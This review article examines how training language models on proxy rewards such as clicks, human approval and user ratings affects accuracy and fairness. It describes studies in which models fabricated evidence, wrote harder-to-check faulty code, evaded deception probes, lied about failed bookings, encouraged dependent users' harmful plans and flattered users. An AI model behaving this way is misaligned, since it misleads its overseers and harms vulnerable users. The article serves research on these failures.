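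Jiang and colleagues report no measure of accuracy. During training, the model's text became irrelevant or repetitive even as the reward kept rising, so they used a second reward model and a small number of human preference ratings to choose an earlier version of the model. Human raters can notice repetition, but a rater who doesn't know the product would probably miss an invented feature.

Advertisers provide some protection against false claims, because they know their products, have to select a suggestion before it runs, and may be legally responsible for its claims. But they also benefit from flattering exaggeration, so the increase in variations doesn't show that the text was accurate. An audit would be fairly easy here, because a checker could compare each suggestion with the advertiser's text it was based on and look for added claims.

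Clicks also measure success before the customer has bought anything. Jiang and colleagues call them a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Clicks don't show whether customers return what they buy.

Other companies also judge generated text by how people respond. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a live test of ad titles written for different groups of users on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. News publishers could also have trouble staying fair to the opposing side. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found that prompting a model to make articles more engaging can unintentionally change their political slant.

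*RELATE* (2026) provides the clearest commercial evidence of a trade-off. It trained a model to write advertising text, using a reward that measured conversion, or how often views led to purchases or other desired actions. Some measures of quality declined when the developers added this reward to a model trained only on the structure of its text. When they also rewarded correctness, relevance and low risk, the conversion measure still improved, but more slowly.

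## Training on the approval of human evaluators

Human evaluators are asked to judge whether the answers a chatbot gives are true, so their approval should follow the truth more closely than clicks or votes do. Wen and colleagues tested whether this still holds after a model is trained on a stand-in for such approval. Approval rose, correctness hardly changed, and evaluators accepted many more wrong answers. Other researchers often cite this result as deception that arose naturally, but a later look at the code suggests that much of the effect may have come from information missing during training.

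### Two tasks with known answers

The experiment needed tasks whose right answers didn't depend on anyone's approval. The reading task used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already settled the right answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

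True correctness, which they call the oracle reward, is the top layer of the three that they distinguish. For the middle layer, human approval, evaluators had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program. The models trained on the bottom layer, automatic stand-ins for that approval:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated verdicts that people in an earlier study had given on arguments about these passages.
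- In a separate run, a general reward model imitated 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

The programming reward matched the evaluators' verdicts more closely than true correctness did. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63), compared with only 0.49 for true correctness.

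Wen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B to answer reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs. They hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to evaluate the answers, and ten students with Python experience to evaluate the programs. The programmers could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after training.

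### What the evaluators accepted

Each model answered 250 questions before and after training. The changes in approval below are in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
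| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports a 1.8-point drop with the general reward model, a figure read from the original chart. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

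An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, since each reading question had two possible answers. Evaluators also seem to have become worse at recognising right answers in that run. Their errors rose by 15.6 percentage points, but their approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed the same, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted must have risen by 10.8 points, and the share that were right but rejected by 4.8 points.

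Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used the full three minutes on the model's answers both before and after its training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

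### How wrong answers got past them

The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, and cited studies of how many billions open access would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. Even genuine statistics of this kind would not have supported the answer, because they would have been about national economies rather than publishers' income.

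The trained model also picked quotations from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its errors about cause and effect became harder to notice. It was more likely to defend the same answer throughout, whereas before training it sometimes switched answers partway through, which exposed the error.

Wrong programs became harder to catch in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for common errors, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

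Some of these changes, such as avoiding contradictions, would improve a correct answer. But evaluators had been using contradictions and careless slips as signs that an answer was wrong, and training removed those signs more effectively than the errors themselves.

### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call it unintended sophistry when a model gets better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although its developers never meant to make it misleading. In intended sophistry, researchers deliberately make a model misleading, for example by telling it to deceive people, training it on examples of sabotage, or designing a reward that is easy to cheat. Researchers often study the intended kind in the hope that their findings will also apply to the unintended kind.

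Wen and colleagues found reason to doubt this when they tested a lie-detection method that uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Earlier researchers had built a probe that could detect almost perfectly when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears, was writing bad code. It scored 99.3%, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues modified the method and tried many settings, but on their own model's programs the best version did little better than guessing.

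The programs may explain the failure as much as any flaw in the probe does. A sleeper agent's bad code comes with a trigger that changes how the model behaves, so the probe has something to detect. A 7-billion-weight model that writes a faulty program may have made a mistake. If nothing inside the model marks the program as faulty, no probe could detect deception in it.

Two studies from 2026 tested probes on newer models that deceived without being told to. One of them, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), gave Llama models awkward facts and had someone ask about them. When the models had been told to deceive, the probe scored the deceptive reply as more deceptive than a truthful one 90% to 100% of the time. Without that instruction, it did so 53% to 72% of the time. At the threshold used in practice, it flagged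 only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the lies were mild. In one example, a supply-planning model had information that a refugee shelter had received only 60% of its promised food. The model reported meeting 82% of its commitments, then disclosed in the next paragraph that the delivery was 40% short.

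The other study, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), got better results. Luikham trained probes on instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B and applied them to scenarios that gave the model a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The best version scored 92% at telling deceptive replies from honest ones, but probes meant to distinguish types of deception correctly identified only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Luikham tested only one model and reported the best result from several places to read its activity, so 92% may be optimistic.

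Neither study repeats the original test, because neither trained its models on approval before testing for uninstructed deception. They do suggest that the failure of one probe on one small model does not generalize to every probe and model. A detector's score on instructed lies is still little help in predicting how many uninstructed ones it would catch.

### Training on correctness alone

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with the oracle reward, which a reading answer earned only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, but on a sample of 160 questions approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong outputs also misled evaluators far less often than after training on the stand-ins.

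In the programming task, evaluators became more confident and their confidence became more accurate. In the reading task, the reward had improved the model's choices but not its arguments, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure, which counts as a lack of approval.

An answer can therefore be true without having a convincing explanation. Anyone can check a program by running it, but there is no similar way to check an unexplained claim about a 5,000-token story, and a developer who judged the reading models by approval could have preferred a less accurate model.

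Models can be trained to write explanations that are easy to check, but combining that goal with correctness has made them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites an earlier model trained to be both right and easy to check. It solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be right solved 80%. Kim and Lee instead used two models, one to solve the problem and one to rewrite the solution for a weaker checker. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a single model trained on both goals. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

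### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the original training was standard practice. Planning to build on the experiment, they first repeated the reading run with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

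A model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, whatever it argues. Chandna and colleagues traced the habit to two gaps in the information that the code supplied:

- The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It had no way to check a quotation or tell which answer was right.
- The persuader received only the first part of the story, because the code cut its input to fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that 86% to 89% no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

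Under these conditions, the persuader usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't penalise a wrong guess. The selection formula's r, the correlation between the score and correctness, was probably close to zero, so more training could raise the score without making answers more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They switched the persuader to Llama-3.1-8B, which could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

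In one more run, they kept the new model and instructions but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the stories mattered for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the reward hacking, as they define it, was gone even without the stories. This run doesn't support their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the new instructions must have removed at least part of it. Their definition is also strict because it requires accuracy to fall. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the two still diverge.

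Correctness rose in the appendix run that used the oracle reward. If the persuader read the same shortened stories in that run, it could still learn something about which answers tend to be right, and the missing story text may have harmed the reward model more than the persuader.

The re-examination covered one of the three runs and included no human evaluators. Each full-story run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the budget didn't cover separate tests of the new model and the new instructions. Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could encourage dense code that is hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. They don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading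 people, and they note that this has happened in live products trained on users' feedback.

### Whether the flaws were realistic

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team in its fourth section. They write that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say nobody told the persuader to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and in their view, using a reward that can be cheated doesn't mean they intended the cheating. They withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check a long text for every answer. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

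Chandna and colleagues answer part of this reply. The judges in the earlier debate experiments it cites also lacked the story, but they had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The critics are also nearly right that the paper never mentioned these limits. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission and presents its training as standard.

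The reply is strongest on the general point that evaluators miss things. But the reward model had less information than the human evaluators it was supposed to represent, who had the passage in front of them. In three minutes, at 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of it or search for a suspicious quotation. A realistic reward model would therefore have access to part of the story, and neither team trained with partial access.

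People who could consult the passage accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, up from 41% to 47%, so arguments developed against a reward model that couldn't see the passage also worked on readers who could. The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on approval makes it happen or that the effect would be this large. Both sides' results fit the narrower claim that a score computed without the evidence rewards whatever sounds plausible, and that supplying the evidence can make the same kind of training improve accuracy.

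### Tests with newer models

Later studies of AI judges support the part of this claim about evidence. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, based on its last five screenshots. When tasks ran past 16 steps, the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because those screenshots could no longer confirm what had happened earlier. *ContextRL* (2026) examined correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning. The reward model caught more of these answers when it received more reference material, and training on the ones it missed made the resulting model worse on most tests.

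*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for the effect in released models that nobody had designed to show it. The study followed three families of open models, based on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, from raw text predictor to finished chatbot. On questions about obscure but real publications and court cases, the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi also trained a scorer on surface features of citations, without telling it whether the cited works existed. It scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

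Most of the increase in fabrication came before any approval score was involved, which weakens the case that training on approval led the models to favour plausibility over truth. Fabrication rose steeply during supervised fine-tuning, when the models imitate example answers, and then levelled off. The raw models also seldom cited anything, which kept their rate low. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on obscure questions, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but it didn't. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the fabrications changed with it.

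In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed human evaluators DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

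Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures show a smaller problem. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, but acceptance of wrong ones only from about 53% to 58%. With 25 people per group and eight questions each, the second increase could easily be due to chance. The explanations may have done less harm than the arguments in the earlier study because they came from models asked to explain or defend an answer, not from models trained on evaluators' verdicts. Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

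## Unequal accuracy between political sides and unequal pressure on users

A chatbot that does well on average can still be unfair to one political side or to some of its users, because an average doesn't show how errors are distributed. If 15% of its claims are false, it may make false claims equally often for every party or mostly for one. If 2% of its replies push someone toward a harmful decision, those replies may be spread randomly across users or go mostly to the most dependent ones.

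### Chatbots in three elections

Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, assigned at random. They ran the experiment before the 2024 US presidential election (about 2,300 participants), the 2025 Canadian federal election (about 1,500) and the 2025 Polish presidential election (about 2,100). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025).

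In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Facts and evidence, such as those about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

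In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, but had not trained them on a persuasiveness score, so the imbalance reflects what the models had already learned.

Training on a persuasiveness score could widen the accuracy gap between political sides. If arguments for one candidate more often need a false claim to score well, the correlation r between persuasiveness and accuracy will be more negative for that candidate, so selecting the most persuasive replies will reduce accuracy more on that side.

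The US results show no sign that the extra errors made the chatbots more persuasive, since the pro-Trump chatbot made more of them and moved opposing voters less. But the two chatbots talked to different voters, and likely Harris voters may have had firmer opinions of Trump than likely Trump voters had of Harris.

### Where the uneven errors could come from

One possible source of the unequal accuracy is the text that models learn from. If more of the text in favour of right-leaning candidates is inaccurate, a model will repeat more errors when it argues for them. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) favour this kind of explanation and write that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's researchers, has compared the result with earlier findings that social media users on the right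 share more inaccurate information than users on the left.

The fact-checking could also be biased. A language model rated the claims, and if it relied on left-leaning sources, it would rate true right-leaning claims too low. Lin and colleagues compared its ratings with those of politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the results supported the finding, which makes a partisan fact-checker a less likely cause. The comparison is less useful for claims that ordinary people can't judge, such as an exact unemployment figure, or if the people and the model rely on the same news coverage.

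Whether a candidate's party is in power may also affect how accurate the model is. A model that argues for a candidate will tend to repeat that candidate's campaign claims, and some campaigns are less accurate than others. In all three elections, the right-leaning candidate was challenging the party that led the government. A challenger has to argue that things are going badly, while the governing party can cite official figures for whatever has improved. The errors might therefore come mostly from arguing for a challenger rather than for the right.

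Three elections are too few to separate these possibilities. If neither ideology nor incumbency mattered, and the accuracy gap in each election were equally likely to favor either side, it would still favor the same side in all three a quarter of the time. Studying elections held under a right-leaning government would help separate ideology from incumbency. Researchers could also give both chatbots the same number of verified facts and tell them to use nothing else. If the gap disappeared, a difference in the models' background knowledge would be the likely cause.

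### Mirror-image requests

A model can treat the two sides unequally without making false claims, for example by writing three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's. Developers look for this by making the same request from opposing political perspectives and comparing the answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. They include requests for essays, funny stories and arguments. A grader model judges whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and the even-handedness score is roughly the share of pairs that pass. Anthropic separately measures how often the tested model refuses and how often it acknowledges the other side.

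In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some models, including Claude, had their usual system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its chatbot) and others had none. Anthropic found that these instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness.

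Later scores are higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. That would reduce the number of uneven pairs from about 69 to 23. Part of the improvement came from requests to convince the user of a position, the type closest to what Lin and colleagues studied.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its three 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) describes an outside test of two of them, in which a judge model from another developer passed 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true pass rate of 90%, so the test can't confirm the 99%.

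Claude models grade the answers in Anthropic's test, including Claude's own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. If each grader passed 90% of pairs, about the average score of the six models, they would agree on 82% by chance. The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

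The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer separately. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, which includes problems such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, amplifying the user's slant, or covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that. Bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier ones. Strongly charged liberal questions pulled models away from neutrality more than strongly charged conservative ones did. Because the test allows one-sided answers when users ask for them, it doesn't measure whether a model writes equally good campaign speeches for both parties.

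OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that this is partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand answered such a question, a rate of 0.01% across all responses could mean that as many as 10% of those answers showed signs of bias.

A model can write equally good essays for both political sides on request and still prefer one side when the user leaves the choice open. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises a study that compared the positions in about 148,000 texts, written by six models on 107 Swedish political issues, with those of the parties in Sweden's 2026 election. The models favoured no single party and mostly ended up near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration,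 crime and gender. Less than a year earlier, Grok 4 had scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which uses mirror-image requests. The version of Grok may have changed, but the two results are compatible even if it didn't.

### When equal treatment and equal accuracy conflict

None of these three tests measures factual accuracy. Anthropic's grader compares the strength of the evidence in the two answers, but an invented statistic can look like strong evidence. A model could therefore pass on every pair even if, like Lin and colleagues' chatbots, it made far more false claims for one side.

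If one side has more reliable evidence, a model may be unable to treat both sides equally and be equally accurate about them. Say that a model knows ten reliable facts in favour of a policy and six against it, and users ask for a persuasive essay on each side. It has at least three options:

- It can make ten claims in each essay. If it invents the four extra claims against the policy, the essay in favour will be 100% accurate and the essay against only 60%.
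- It can make six claims in each essay. Both will be accurate, but the essay in favour will leave out four relevant facts, and the evidence will look more balanced than it is.
- It can make ten claims in one essay and six in the other. Both will be accurate and complete, but a grader that looks for similar depth may mark the pair as uneven.

The essays with ten and six claims are the fairest to the evidence, but training the model on such a grader's score would teach it not to write them. Equal accuracy is not a sufficient goal either, because a model could achieve it by adding falsehoods to the more accurate essay.

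Factual accuracy and even-handedness, both among Anthropic's stated aims, don't conflict on every topic. On a question of values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, both sides may have more good arguments than fit in an essay. But on topics where the evidence is lopsided, a developer would have to measure accuracy and even-handedness separately to see whether one was improving while the other got worse.

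### Learning whom to manipulate

Training can also make a model treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. A user reveals personal details in the conversation that the model can adapt to, whereas the model usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator.

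The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Another language model played users who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot therapist, booked a ticket, asked for advice about trying something risky, or asked about politics. It also rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the researchers kept the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the good examples and fewer like the bad ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

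When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them after a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, also became more harmful after this training.

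People who talk to a therapist often want honest advice, so the researchers also mixed two kinds of user in these conversations. Most users had a background note describing them as independent, and they didn't reward harmful encouragement. The others had a note suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

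A small share of users can affect training this much because training uses only the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations. The good examples come from the highest-rated sixteenth, which is 6.25% of all conversations. If the susceptible users give the highest ratings, 2% of users can supply almost a third of the good examples.

### Why the average hides the harm

The invented ratings below show how a score can favour a model that targets a minority of users. In this example, 98% of users are ordinary and 2% are susceptible.

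| What the model does | Ordinary users' rating | Susceptible users' rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 7 | 5 | 6.96 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only susceptible users' harmful plans | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

The model that targets susceptible users has the highest average satisfaction rating, so training on these ratings favours it. Its average is 0.08 points higher than that of the model that gives everyone good advice. Its share of harmful replies is also higher, at 2% rather than 0% overall and 100% rather than 0% among susceptible users.

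Standard safety tests may not catch this either. Williams and colleagues gave their models public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. One likely reason is that the test questions don't include a note about a dependent user, so nothing in them triggers the harmful behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy conversations.

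Checking the training conversations directly works better when the harm is obvious. Another model could recognise most of the harmful therapy replies, but it often missed subtler manipulation in the booking conversations. After conversations flagged by a judge model were removed, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. In its private reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so reading that reasoning would also have been misleading.

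To target a group, a model also has to recognise it. Let q be the probability that a particular user is susceptible. With the ratings in the table, encouraging a harmful plan scores higher than good advice if

9q + 2(1 − q) > 5q + 7(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 5/9, or about 56%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a single clue can raise q that far only if it is more than 61 times as common among them as among everyone else. The background notes were clues of this strength, since they came close to stating which group a user belonged to.

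Williams and colleagues also tried less direct clues about which users were susceptible. When the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. When the conversations began identically, so that it had to identify susceptible users from what they wrote next, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others. But half the users in these tests were susceptible, so the results don't show that a model could find a susceptible 2% from subtle hints. Longer conversations and a memory of earlier ones would give it more evidence, though.

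The study had no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that some scenarios are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the risk remains if even a small share of real users reward harmful replies. That is a reasonable argument for taking the problem seriously, but it doesn't establish how often such harm would occur in a real product.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

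OpenAI has used real users' approval in this way. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

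A fairly small change in weighting can be enough to make flattery more common. If a flattering reply loses 0.2 points on the main signal and gains 0.3 on user ratings, it loses 0.05 points overall when the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%. When each has 50%, the reply gains 0.05 points, and training starts to reinforce flattery.

OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. In effect, OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to check the result, so a model that had learned to put approval ahead of honesty would probably pass.

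An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's published guidelines, which have a section on avoiding sycophancy.

The incident shows that a leading developer's tests can miss a change in behaviour that becomes clear within days of release. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the change, because OpenAI altered several things at once. OpenAI's reports don't break the effect down by type of user, so they don't show whether the model targeted vulnerable people as the simulated therapist did. The company found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users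 at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would have reached half a million people.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good. In August 2026, its safety report on an update to GPT-5.6 included separate tests for users under 18 for the first time. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the update, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those settings. Separate tests can reveal harm that doesn't show up in an average, but only for groups that the developer thinks to test.

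## Whether the true side has an advantage

A chatbot answering a question can usually choose which answer to defend, unlike a prosecutor or a salesperson, who has to argue for an assigned side. If true answers were easier to defend than false ones, training the chatbot on a persuasiveness score would push it toward true answers, even if nobody checked its facts. Researchers can test this by having the same model argue for the true side in some conversations and the false side in others, then comparing how much people's beliefs change.

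### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government uses chemical trails from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. An automatic fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always on the true side.

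The table shows how many points average belief moved. In every row except the third, the instructions allowed the model to lie.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
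| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models could lie, neither side had a consistent advantage. When arguing for a theory, Claude raised belief the most, even though it made fewer false claims (41%) than Grok (82%) or Gemini (89%). Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this result fits the earlier finding from political conversations that true and false claims are about equally persuasive.

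The true side did produce more very large changes in belief. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points against the theory, and 7% moved that far toward it. An average of belief shifts would not show this difference, but a score that counted only large changes would favour the true side.

In the first two experiments, participants rated the model more highly when it argued for the false side. With the unguarded GPT-4o, people who heard the case for their theory gave the model 6.2 out of 10 for telling them something new, compared with 5.1 among those who heard the case against. They also found its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. This may be partly because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so a model arguing for the theory was agreeing with them. It isn't clear that the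 pattern holds for newer models, because models arguing against the theories received the higher ratings in one analysis that pools all four experiments.

The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers spoke to participants who had heard the case for a theory. They told them that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. But this correction came immediately and with an admission of deception, which might not happen when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

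### Limiting the model to accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments became much less persuasive, while its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. In these conversations, it often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. But their figures imply that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. Across all conversations, belief rose by an average of 4.6 points, so the other 85% must have raised it by about 7.8 points, about 4 points less than without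 the restriction. The failed conversations account for the remaining 3 points or so.

Even so, 7.8 points is a substantial effect for mostly accurate claims in support of mostly false theories. Costello and colleagues call this selective use of true statements paltering. In the second experiment, where GPT-4o was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. These participants evidently didn't treat missing context as bad news, which the theory of unraveling suggests could have protected them.

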